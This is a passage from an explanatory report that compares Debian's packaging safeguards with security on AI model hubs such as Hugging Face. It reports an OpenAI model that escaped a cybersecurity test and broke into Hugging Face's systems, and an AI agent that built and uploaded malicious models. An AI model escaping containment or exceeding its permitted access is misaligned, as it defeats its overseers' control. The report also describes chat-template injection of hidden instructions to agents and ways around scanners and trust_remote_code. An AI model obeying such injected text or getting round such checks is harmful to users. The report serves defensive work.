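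Installing the corrected package didn't repair keys that people had already made. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily after the announcement and found 751 with vulnerable certificates, which their owners were extremely slow to replace. Böck (2024) reports in *The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys* that hundreds of organisations' email-signing setups, including some at Cisco, Oracle and GitHub, still used weak keys from this flaw in early 2024.

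A maintainer who adapts a program can accidentally make it less safe and pass the mistake on to everyone downstream. People who convert or quantize models and publish the result take a similar risk, and they may find their mistakes harder to spot because they can't read the weights they are changing.

### How well malware scanners work

Automatic scanning could catch some of what maintainers miss, but distributions have little experience with it. Vu and colleagues interviewed two maintainers each from Debian and Arch, and one each from Alpine, Ubuntu and Wolfi. Only Wolfi actively scanned for malware. The others mostly relied on reproducible builds and signatures. They worried about who would pay for scanners and who would go through the alerts, and they were hostile to checking contributors' identities. Some saw their slow releases as a passive defence.

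Three of the researchers work for Chainguard, which makes Wolfi and one of the six tools in the study, Malcontent. The results were not favorable to Malcontent. In the first test, the researchers ran five of the tools on 30 malicious packages from Python, JavaScript and Ruby registries, and on the source code of programs in Wolfi, which they assumed to be harmless. They counted a package as flagged if it set off at least one alert.

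| Tool | Malicious packages flagged | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 22 of 30 | 59 of 1,855 (3%) |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 29 of 30 | 1,046 of 1,775 (59%) |
| Packj | 18 of 29 | 790 of 1,183 (67%) |
| Malcontent | 16 of 30 | 934 of 1,856 (50%) |
| Bandit4Mal (Python only) | 4 of 10 | 286 of 891 (32%) |

VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of nearly 90 security vendors, did best by far, but its false alarms still outnumbered its correct ones by more than two to one, and a real archive would contain a much smaller share of malware. Malcontent flagged malicious and harmless packages at almost the same rate. VirusTotal did worse when the malware was harder to recognise. When the researchers inserted malicious code into ordinary programs and compiled them, it found only 9 of 30.

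Wolfi uses Malcontent more sensibly. It compares the alerts for each new version with those for the previous one and holds back the update if a serious new alert appears. The researchers tested this idea on 40 updates, ten of which added malware. Malcontent caught four of the ten and raised false alarms on eight of the other 30. Capslock, which analyzes what a program can do, caught six and raised twelve false alarms. These tests were small and used partly artificial malware, but they give distributions little reason to rely on scanners alone.

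### Where the protection comes from

Restricting who can publish seems to provide much of the protection. The XZ attacker worked for about three years to gain the kind of access that attackers on the AUR got by opening an account. Few people will make that effort, and those who do can't easily repeat it across a thousand packages. But a distribution also trusts upstream developers, so one patient attacker can reach many users.

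Delay is probably the next most useful protection. It gives people time to find malware that causes noticeable problems, and Debian's long release cycle kept the XZ backdoor from reaching most Debian users. Delay did not help users of Debian's flawed OpenSSL package, because the weak keys it generated looked normal.

Accountability helps more with repair than with prevention. Freund knew whom to contact, and Debian could withdraw the bad version from one central archive and send everyone a replacement. A named maintainer has a reputation to lose, but this does little to deter someone using an invented identity.

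Code inspection is the part of distribution review with the weakest evidence. Maintainers let through both the XZ backdoor and the OpenSSL mistake, although the relevant code was there to read. These failures may understate the value of inspection, because a suspicious package that a maintainer declines to upload is unlikely to be counted, and the prospect of review may deter some attackers. Still, most of the measurable benefit comes from practices that don't require anyone to understand the code.

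That is encouraging for models, since a hub could restrict publishers and delay releases without being able to interpret the weights. But delay might work less well for models, because Freund found the XZ backdoor only after it made logins half a second slower, and a backdoor in a model's weights needs no extra calculations, so it wouldn't slow anything down.

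## Reviewing the code that comes with a model

Many attacks on people who download models use ordinary code, or files that a program treats as instructions, rather than the neural network itself. A Debian maintainer could review both with the skills that any other package requires. Most of this material is short, but finding all of it is harder than reviewing it, because some of it can be in places that look like plain data.

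### Where code gets in

The best-known place to find code in a model is the pickle file, which can run code as it loads. PyTorch, a popular library for building and training neural networks, now has a stricter way to read these files, called `weights_only`. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) explains that this setting accepts only arrays of numbers and a few simple types, and stops the file from importing anything else. It is on by default in PyTorch 2.6 and later, so malicious pickles mainly threaten PyTorch users who have an older version or turn the setting off. Other libraries are less strict. For example, the documentation for scikit-learn, a popular library for simpler kinds of machine learning, still lists ordinary pickle files as one way to save a model.

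Code can also come from custom Python files in a model's repository, which the developers name in the model's configuration file. Hugging Face's transformers library is supposed to refuse to run these files unless the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code then has the same access to the computer as any other Python program the user runs. The option applies to all the files at once, so a user who wants a new way of processing text has to accept whatever else the publisher put in them. The publisher can also change the files later, unless the user asks for a fixed revision.

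Chat templates are also small programs, written in a language called Jinja, and an attacker can abuse them in two ways. The cruder way is to break out of the template engine and run commands on the computer. This mostly threatens servers that use plain Jinja, because transformers runs templates in a sandbox and llama.cpp uses a restricted engine. The other way, which needs no break-out, is to have the template add text to the conversation that the user never sees, as Pillar Security showed in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* in July 2025. The added text can make a model that only chats give bad advice, and it may get an agent that can run commands to run a harmful one.

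An attacker can also hide a program at the end of a GGUF file. The start of the file records where each block of weights begins and ends, and llama.cpp doesn't read anything after the last block. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that a program added there doesn't change how the model loads or behaves. The program can't start by itself, so the attacker also needs a way to extract and run it. Safetensors files don't have this problem, because the loader rejects any file with leftover bytes.

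Sometimes the attacker asks the user to run the code. In May 2026, a repository posing as an OpenAI release included a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. The repository was among Hugging Face's top trending and had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). A maintainer who opened the script would have had a good chance of noticing that it fetched another program from the internet.

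### How much code there is

Only a small share of models come with custom Python code. Siddiq and colleagues searched five platforms for repositories that contained it, identified which files could run when a user loaded the model, and scanned those files with several security checkers. One checker, Bandit, looks for code patterns that often cause security problems.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Flagged by Bandit, of those with custom code |
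|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.7% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.9% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.7% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% |

The shares may overstate how many models need custom code, because the researchers counted any repository containing a Python file with a certain name, even if the model would load without it. They counted every OpenMMLab repository, since the platform has its own loading library. The totals also partly overlap because OpenCSG copied thousands of repositories from other sites.

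Each repository contains little code. The researchers collected 128,487 Python files and found that 67,009 of them could run during loading, about one and a half per repository. Many are probably copies, since people who fine-tune a model usually keep its architecture and can reuse the original developer's files.

Bandit's results suggest careless programming more than attacks. On Hugging Face, 78% of its findings were `assert` statements, which programmers commonly use to check their assumptions and which are mostly harmless. Semgrep, another checker, flagged 4.6% of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories, most often for loading pickles unsafely. The Python code that a user agrees to run may therefore open a pickle file, and a maintainer would have to check for that too.

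PyTorch Hub is gated, which makes it the closest of the five hubs to a distribution. Bandit still flagged 12 of its 26 repositories, often for running system commands, so a short, selected list doesn't guarantee clean code. With so few repositories, and no evidence that the flagged code was malicious, these results don't show that PyTorch Hub is more dangerous than Hugging Face.

### When the trust setting fails

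`trust_remote_code` can protect users only if the library always requires their permission before running a publisher's code. In July 2026, researchers at Zafran Security described several ways around the setting in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. People download the library about seven million times a month. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces all the flaws to one design mistake. The library checked for custom code while downloading a repository, then chose what to load in a separate step. If the second step found code that the first had missed, the library ran it without the user's permission.

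In one variant, the attacker only had to give a file a name that the check overlooked. Another relied on the publisher changing the configuration between two download requests about 0.3 seconds apart. This would be hopeless against a particular person, but the publisher of a popular model could keep switching the configuration back and forth until a change fell between some users' requests. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the flaws as high-severity.

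The variants most relevant to a distribution involved models already on the user's disk. When a user loaded a model from a local folder, diffusers skipped the download step and the check along with it. Debian delivers packages as local files, so if it had distributed image models, the setting would not have protected its users. The maintainer would have needed to remove unwanted code before shipping the model.

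Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and on 30 April Hugging Face released a fixed version that checks for permission at the point where the code loads. Debian had nothing to fix because it doesn't carry diffusers, and its *CVE-2026-44513* page marks one group of the flaws "NOT-FOR-US" for that reason. Anyone who had installed diffusers from PyPI had to find out about the flaws and upgrade the package themselves.

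transformers had a different flaw with a similar result. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, describes how a single field in a model's configuration file could make the library download and run Python code from another repository, even with `trust_remote_code` off. It affected users who had installed an optional package for faster calculations on graphics processors. People had downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times before the fix. A reviewer who only looked for Python files in the model's own repository would have found none.

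Digregorio and colleagues found six more previously unknown flaws in loading tools advertised as secure, each of which let a crafted model run arbitrary code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a library that stores a model's structure as JSON, a plain text data format. JSON can't run code, but Keras uses it to determine which Python objects to create, and an attacker could exploit that step. The researchers also surveyed practitioners and found that labels such as "safe mode" made people trust the tools more than they should have.

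A maintainer therefore has to consider the model and its loader together. Debian can do this more easily for llama.cpp, which it already packages and can fix. For diffusers, someone would have to package the library first and then keep up with its security fixes.

### Attacks found in November 2026

In 2024, Zhao, Wang and colleagues built a scanner called MalHug and found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 (*Models Are Codes*). They focused on code that runs during loading, such as malicious pickles. By late 2026, attackers were also using chat templates.

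On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), these included 226,310 GGUF repositories with 2.56 petabytes of weights. The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them and checked GGUF files for data after the weights. It found five malicious repositories from two accounts. By the next day, the five repositories had 2,428 downloads in total. Düzgün's article notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, although its title calls them victims. Nobody knows how many computers the malware infected.

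An account called Mir2k was responsible for two of the five. Both models contained a Windows program, hidden after the weights, that could steal passwords, record the screen and mine cryptocurrency. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that the account uploaded them with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates made the model begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user copied and ran it. Loading the file alone did not cause an infection.

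This two-stage approach would defeat a review done only on entry. Debian's NEW queue has the same weakness, since most updates skip it. The maintainer's comparison of the old and new versions would be more useful here, because the weights had not changed and the maintainer would only have to read a short template with a strange new instruction in it.

The other three repositories belonged to an account called timdedid. When the user's message contained a common two-word phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. A reviewer could still have rejected the template, because there is no good reason for a chat template to include an instruction to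 download and run something.

Five repositories out of more than three million is reassuringly few, but the count covers only the methods that Düzgün looked for. It also can't be compared directly with MalHug's 91, because most of MalHug's work concerned other kinds of file.

Two days before the scan, the security company JFrog had reported an attack using malicious models. JFrog was highly confident that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested them, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

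The first model was disguised as a version of Meta's Llama. Its custom Python files and two pickle files contained the same credential-stealing code, and its chat template contained code meant to break out of the template engine. The credential-stealing code ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published the agent's API key and database password on Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account published a second model that contained only code and no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

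Current versions of PyTorch and transformers would have blocked the pickles and the template by default. The custom Python files would still have run for anyone who turned on `trust_remote_code`. A maintainer could have rejected the first model quickly, because two of its Python files had "evil" in their names. Few attackers will choose such obvious names, but code that collects and uploads passwords is suspicious in any model, and a reviewer doesn't have to understand neural networks to see that.

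### What Hugging Face's scanners miss

Hugging Face runs several automatic checks on what people upload. Digregorio and colleagues list the antivirus program ClamAV, a scanner that looks for suspicious imports in pickle files, a search for passwords and keys that publishers left in by accident, and outside services from Protect AI and JFrog. Kaggle, another large hub, doesn't publicly document any malware or pickle scanning of contributed models.

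A flag doesn't work like a rejection from Debian's archive. Hugging Face has generally shown the result as a warning beside the file and left the file available, and its staff can disable the repository later. The models that Düzgün found were still online when the findings came out on 27 November, and by 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five. (One copy remained on Ollama, another site for sharing models.)

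Files can also be available before the scans have finished. In March 2026, researchers found a repository that was labelled as a Qwen2 language model but contained only a 10-kilobyte pickle, which gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. The repository had been up for three days and had 108 downloads. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that every scanner had either found no issue or still had the file in its queue. Hugging Face could hold uploads back until all the scans were complete, as Debian holds packages until its own checks pass. That wouldn't help where a scanner had already missed the malware, but a human reviewer might have noticed that the file was far too small to be a language model.

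Attackers can also get past a scanner by compressing their files. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face with the same kind of remote-control code, as heise online's *Hugging Face* reported. The attackers had used an unusual compression format that Hugging Face's pickle scanner couldn't handle, according to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*. Mir2k also compressed the hidden program in one of its two models, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises.

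Large models are also harder to scan. According to Hugging Face's documentation, as cited by Cornelißen, the virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, although Digregorio and colleagues describe it as covering every upload. Even a heavily compressed version of a nine-billion-weight model, such as one of Mir2k's, is normally larger than 4 GB. Scanning such files in full would take more computing, but a program can use the GGUF layout to find where the weights end and scan only what follows.

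Antivirus and pickle scanners flagged none of the five models, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). That isn't surprising for the three timdedid models, because their harmful part was an instruction in plain English, with no malicious program for the scanners to recognise.

Custom Python code may get even less attention. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV and three model scanners on the repositories they had collected, and none flagged the code that runs during loading. That code may have been harmless, but these tools mainly inspect saved model files and were not designed to review a repository's Python. Because of this gap, Hugging Face showed no warning for the second model in the JFrog case, which had no pickle to scan.

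### Converting the weights

A maintainer could remove much of the danger by converting a model to a safer format before distributing it. For a pickle checkpoint, the maintainer would open the file on an isolated machine with PyTorch's restricted reader, save the arrays as safetensors, confirm that every number is the same in both versions, and then discard the original. This is a much stronger check than anyone had for Debian's change to OpenSSL, but it doesn't work for quantization, which changes the numbers on purpose.

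GGUF files need different treatment because the format allows extra data. Düzgün released gguf-radar, a tool that looks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, then writes a clean copy with the weights unchanged. Cornelißen hadn't tested it and advised people to read its code before using it, which is sensible for a security tool that was two days old. A distribution could package and review such a tool once, then use it on every GGUF file.

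Conversion should cause problems for very few language models, because their checkpoints usually consist of arrays that any of these formats can hold. It causes problems for more models in other kinds of machine learning. People can convert some scikit-learn models to ONNX, a format that allows only a fixed set of operations, but many types have no converter. If a Keras model contains a developer's own Python functions, someone would have to rewrite them.

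Conversion doesn't change code elsewhere in the repository. It would have had no effect on the second model in the JFrog case, which had no weights to convert. Chat templates usually remain after conversion too, since safetensors repositories keep them in a separate file and GGUF converters copy them into the new file.

### Refusing custom code

The next option is to accept only models that run on standard, reviewed libraries. By Siddiq and colleagues' counts, a distribution that did this would lose at most 1.74% of the repositories on Hugging Face, 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, along with everything on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab.

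Users would probably notice the loss more than these percentages suggest. Developers mostly need custom code for new architectures, so the excluded models would include some of the most interesting recent releases. Siddiq and colleagues' example of a model with custom code is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best open models when it came out in January 2025. For popular models the loss is often temporary, because the developers of the standard libraries add support for the architecture later, and Debian's users are used to waiting for new versions.

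llama.cpp doesn't execute Python from a model repository, so its users can run a model with a new architecture only after the developers add that architecture to the program itself. Debian's maintainer can then review the change with the rest of the source.

To enforce the rule, a maintainer should delete the Python files, remove any reference to them from the configuration, and test that the model loads with no network connection. Turning off `trust_remote_code` isn't reliable, given the flaws in diffusers and transformers. The offline test matters because the flaw in transformers let the library fetch code from somewhere else.

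### Moving the code into a package

If enough people want a model that needs custom code, a maintainer could take the Python files out of the repository and turn them into an ordinary Debian package. The package would have a named maintainer, a copyright file and a version number, and would go through the NEW queue. The model's configuration would then refer to the installed package, and the publisher could no longer change the code without the maintainer's involvement.

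In principle this excludes no models, but in practice it excludes every model whose code nobody volunteers to maintain. Maintainers would also have to keep working after the first upload, since custom code can stop working when the library it depends on changes. One package could serve a whole family of models, though, because fine-tuned versions generally use the same architecture as the original. The initial review would usually be a small job by Debian's standards, because a typical repository has only one or two files to read. But a reviewer could still miss well-hidden malicious code, as Debian's maintainers did with XZ Utils.

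Maintainers could do the same for chat templates and lose almost no usable models. ThreatRoundup recommends supplying a reviewed template in a separate file instead of trusting the one inside the model. Most derived models can use the original developer's template, so a distribution could keep a package of approved templates and review a new one only when it differs from all of them. Such a package would have protected users from both accounts that Düzgün found. timdedid's hidden instruction would never have reached the agent, and nothing would have prompted anyone to unpack the program at the end of Mir2k's file.

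## Establishing which model was downloaded and what it depends on

Reviewing a model's code does little good if the user then downloads a different model. Debian users rarely have this problem because each package name refers to one package in the archive, apt checks that the file is the one Debian published, and the package's dependencies come from the same archive. Open model hubs currently provide only some of these protections.

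### Impersonation

A Debian user who types `apt install llama.cpp` can get only one package, and a stranger can't upload a different program under that name. On Hugging Face, a model's full name consists of an account name and a model name. Account names are unique, but anyone can call their own model "qwen2", so users have to know which account belongs to the real developer.

In October 2026, the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026). The attackers had started in September. They presented the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2, a popular family of language models, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total, including 28,412 of `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`. That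 repository contained no neural network, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner and disguised it as a Linux system process. Some of the other versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server.

The script ran only if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, and many of the downloads probably caused no infection. But some servers were certainly infected. Pluto saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

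The campaign continued after Pluto complained and Hugging Face and ModelScope took down the first group of accounts. Within days, the attacker had published 19 more repositories. When Antipov's article came out on 31 October, a copy of the main repository was still available from another account. New accounts are free, so an attacker can keep doing this for as long as it's worthwhile.

A distribution could have prevented nearly all of this without inspecting any files. A maintainer packaging Qwen2 would get it from its developers' account, and users would request it by the name the distribution gave it. Users can't easily protect themselves by reading more carefully. HiddenLayer found that the repository imitating an OpenAI release in May 2026 had a model card copied almost word for word from the real one. The most reliable clue was therefore the account name, "Open-OSS".

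### Abandoned names

An attacker can also take over a name that used to be genuine. Suppose a research group publishes a popular model and later renames or deletes its account. Tutorials and programs still contain the old name. If the hub lets someone else register it, that person can upload a model under the original's full name, and every program that uses the old name will download the new model. Researchers have demonstrated this attack on Hugging Face and named it AI-jacking.

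Taking over a released account name on a hub resembles taking over an orphaned package on the Arch User Repository, but it may be worse, because the victims don't see a change of owner. In Debian, the name of an abandoned package still belongs to the project. A hub could get much of the same protection by never releasing an account name that has been used to publish a model. This would take little effort, although some people would complain about being refused a name they wanted.

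### Pinning a version

Even the right name can lead to different files at different times, because publishers can change a model whenever they like and programs that download from Hugging Face fetch the latest version by default. The Mir2k account, which Düzgün investigated, relied on this to swap its chat templates.

Honest publishers also change their models with little explanation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, compared 17 weekly snapshots of all of Hugging Face from 2025. One in ten models changed during that time, but only 0.1% of the information about these updates appeared in the models' metadata. To find out what had changed, a user would usually have had to compare the files.

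Users can avoid unexpected changes by pinning a version. Git gives every saved state of a repository an identifier calculated from its contents. A user who requests a model by that identifier gets the same files even if the publisher later changes the repository. Anyone who had pinned one of Mir2k's models before the swap would have kept the harmless template.

An identifier in a download request only specifies which version the hub should send. For protection against a dishonest or compromised hub, the user also needs a hash (a checksum) of each file and a program that checks the downloaded files against those hashes. The hashes have to come from a source the attacker can't change.

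A user who pins a version also stops getting corrections. Debian has people who repair old versions, but few models have anyone doing this.

### How model signing works

A hash can show that a file hasn't changed, but it doesn't show who published it. For that, the publisher has to sign the model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for this, which builds on Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), the signature covers the hash of each file in the model's folder. The process goes roughly like this:

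1. The publisher's signing program calculates a hash of every file, including the configuration, the tokenizer and each part of the weights. Large models often have dozens of weight files.
2. The program writes a list of the file names and their hashes, called a manifest.
3. It reduces the manifest to a single hash and signs that. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore does this step for any kind of content, so the size of the model makes no difference to the signature.
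4. The publisher uploads the model with a small file that holds the manifest, the signature and whatever a user needs to check them.
5. The user's program checks the signature, calculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If a single file has changed, the check fails.

The publisher can sign with a private key, as Debian's uploaders do, but must then keep the key safe for years. Sigstore also offers "keyless" signing, which *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example on GitHub, and a Sigstore service issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to the signature. A public log records the signature, and users check the log instead of collecting publishers' keys. This leaves no long-term key to steal, but someone who takes over the account can sign as its owner, though the owner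 might spot the false signature in the log.

### The difference from Debian's signed index

apt users never have to decide whose signature to accept, because Debian's archive key covers every package. With model signing, each publisher has a separate identity, and the user has to know which one to expect. A user who accepts any valid signature gets very little protection, since the people behind `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny` could have signed their script perfectly well under their own account.

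The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) argues that letting the recipient decide whom to trust is an advantage, because it makes it easier to react when someone in the chain turns out to be compromised. That is reasonable for a company with a security team, but most people who want to try a language model at home don't know which account or email address signs for Qwen and are unlikely to look it up.

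A distribution could look up the right identity for each model on users' behalf. Debian's maintainers often do the same for ordinary programs by storing the upstream developer's public key in the `debian` folder, so their tools can check each new release against it. A list of the right identities for a few hundred popular models would be short, and someone could keep it up to date without downloading any weights.

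Debian's index also shows which version is current. A model's signature doesn't expire when the publisher releases a better version, so an attacker who controlled a hub could send users an old model with a known flaw, and the signature would still be valid. The signature also doesn't record where the file came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* treats this as a weakness, because the same package has identical signatures on two registries and a user can't tell which one delivered it. For models it is also convenient, because one signature from the developers would work on Hugging Face, ModelScope or a mirror run by a distribution.

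### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or account signed these exact files. It doesn't prove that this person is honest (the XZ attacker was a genuine maintainer), that nobody stole the account, or that the model is any good. If the weights contain a backdoor, a signature can help trace who is responsible, but it doesn't help the user detect the backdoor.

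Publishers often sign only some of the files in a model release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through unsigned templates and similar files that leaves the signature on the weights valid. The attack is impossible if the publisher signs the whole release and the user's program checks all of it before running the model. But this rarely happens on open hubs, where people tend to treat templates and configuration files as freely editable. Debian avoids the problem because a package is a single file, so apt can't check only part of it.

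Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for signing models in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*. They adapt a standard diagram of the points at which someone can attack open-source software, replacing the build with training. An attacker could change the training code, compromise a library it depends on, interfere with training, upload a modified model or break into the hub. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that researchers have studied poisoned training data at length but paid too little attention to the other attacks, even though some of them have already happened.

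They present signing as a first step that provides "a basic notion of integrity", which seems about right. Signing deals well with a modified upload or a compromised hub, but it does nothing about an attack during training, since the publisher would unknowingly sign the damaged model. To address such attacks, they propose that publishers also prove cryptographically that a particular item was, or wasn't, in the training data. This could help someone who has discovered a poisoned dataset and wants to know which models used it. But the publisher could still have trained the model on other data, so the proof is only as good as the evidence that the data it covers was the data used.

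### How many publishers sign

At an industry meeting in September 2024, one participant said that confirming a downloaded model came from its claimed author was still an open problem (*S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, 2025). The technical part of that problem now has a good solution, but few people use it.

Nvidia signs all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, and Google has been working on a prototype for Kaggle, according to HiddenLayer, which helped develop the standard with both companies. This is progress, but outsiders can't publish on NGC, so its users were already fairly safe from impersonation. Signatures would help more on an open hub such as Hugging Face, and Nvidia might introduce them there once it owns the company.

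Signatures also have to be checked. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, which studies how companies deliver models to their servers, found in July 2026 that checking a signature at download was still a manual step. Debian's apt checks signatures automatically, and users have to take deliberate steps to bypass the check. Very few people would verify every package update by hand, and there is no reason to expect people who download models to be more diligent.

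### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI model that had escaped from a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's production systems, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with public models.

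Hugging Face had verified that its published packages and container images were clean, but for the models it could report only that it had found nothing wrong. The assurance about the models is much weaker, and probably has to be, because the company knows what its own packages should contain, but other people made the millions of models on its servers.

Signatures made outside the hub would have let users check for themselves. An intruder who swaps a model's weights on the hub's servers can also replace any hash the hub displays beside them, but can't forge the publisher's signature, because the publisher's key or login is kept elsewhere. If the hub itself signed the models, an intruder in its systems might be able to sign the altered files too.

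An attacker who steals an upload password can publish a new version under a famous laboratory's name, but can't sign it as the laboratory without also compromising its signing account.

Signing protects users from altered models only if their programs refuse unsigned files. Otherwise an intruder can delete the signature, and the altered model will look like most models, which were never signed. A distribution could require signatures for the models it lists long before a hub could require them from everyone.

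### Tracing a compressed model to its parent

Someone can know who published a model file without knowing which model it was derived from. Suppose they download a 4-bit GGUF version of a legal assistant that another person fine-tuned from Qwen1.5-0.5B. According to Chen and colleagues, Qwen1.5-0.5B had 32,497 directly derived models in June 2025, more than any other model on Hugging Face.

The user first needs to know that the GGUF file is a compressed copy of the assistant. The fine-tuner's signature can't show this, because quantization changes the stored numbers, so the hashes no longer match. The person who made the GGUF file could sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file just as easily. To verify the file, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get the same file, as Debian's rebuilders do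 with packages.

Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. Only 19 stated which release of llama.cpp the publisher had used. It is a little unfair to expect a complete record, because the GGUF format has no place for the compiler and its settings, which can affect the result. The starting materials were available for 148 of the repositories.

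The researchers then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that had disclosed more than most. They couldn't reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format from the published information alone. The missing details were a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some of the models, how strongly the publisher had compressed each part of the network. After supplying these details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on an ordinary PC processor and five of eight on an ARM processor.

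The poor records are a small obstacle. Liu and Tsai also found a compiler setting that gave the same result on every machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality. A distribution could use that setting to convert the developers' signed weights itself, just as Debian compiles programs from source instead of accepting upstream's compiled files. Its users would no longer have to trust an unknown converter, but they would still have to trust the original weights, because a faithful conversion of a malicious model produces a malicious GGUF file.

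### The base model and the data

The next step is to trace the legal assistant back to Qwen1.5-0.5B. Hugging Face lets publishers declare which model theirs came from, and by June 2025 they had declared about 540,000 such links among 1.82 million models. Chen and colleagues checked these declarations in a random sample of 378 from the most popular tenth of text-generation models. The declared parent was correct 97% of the time, but the declarations covered only 69% of the real links. The user would therefore have nearly a one in three chance of finding no record of the base model.

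Publishers left out a good deal of other information too:

| Missing information | Share of sampled models |
|---|---|
| Performance figures | 83% |
| Training dataset (where the model needed one) | 77% |
| Prompt template (language models only) | 34% |
| Licence | 28% |

These are popular models, and the less popular ones are probably worse. Stalnaker (2025) had earlier examined 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*. Chen and colleagues, summarizing this and related work, write that more than half of the entries lacked even a prose description. They also think Stalnaker's approach, which traces each model back along a single line, is too simple. People often merge several models into one, and the largest merge Chen and colleagues found had 65 declared parents. To check that model's origins, a maintainer would have to trace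 all 65 and then their ancestors.

A model's dependencies can usually be traced only as far as its training data. The person who fine-tuned the legal assistant chose some set of legal texts, and Qwen's developers trained the base model on a far larger collection. Even where a publisher names a dataset, its contents may have changed since, as can happen with models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that there is no efficient way to tie evidence about training data to the models derived from it, and that some models in commercial use involve dozens of contributors. If each contributor signed their own part, checking all the signatures would take a lot of work.

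Carelessness is only part of the reason these records are incomplete. A Debian package can't be built correctly without its dependencies, so a maintainer who leaves one out usually finds out within minutes. But a fine-tuned model runs just as well with its "base model" field empty, so publishers forget to fill it in or don't bother. A hub could improve the records by asking for this information at upload, and a distribution could refuse models without it, but neither could be certain that the information was true.

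### Python packages

The legal assistant's developers also relied on ordinary software: PyTorch and transformers for fine-tuning, a script for converting the model to GGUF, and dozens of smaller packages that these depend on. An attacker who compromised any of this software could have altered the model or stolen the developers' passwords.

In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI with the same name as a component that PyTorch's experimental builds normally took from PyTorch's own server. Python's installer took the PyPI copy instead, and the package collected private data from the computers of people who installed it. Debian users who haven't added other sources avoid this kind of mix-up because apt gets a package and its dependencies from the same archive.

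Known flaws are more common than deliberate attacks. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier research showing that repositories for language-model software often depend on packages with known vulnerabilities, and that models' own dependencies are often implicit and poorly tracked. Dependency records matter most after someone discovers a problem. If a version of PyTorch turned out to contain malicious code, Debian could search its `.buildinfo` files for every package built with that version. Nobody could make a similar list of models on Hugging Face, because publishers seldom record which versions they trained with.

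### Downloads at run time

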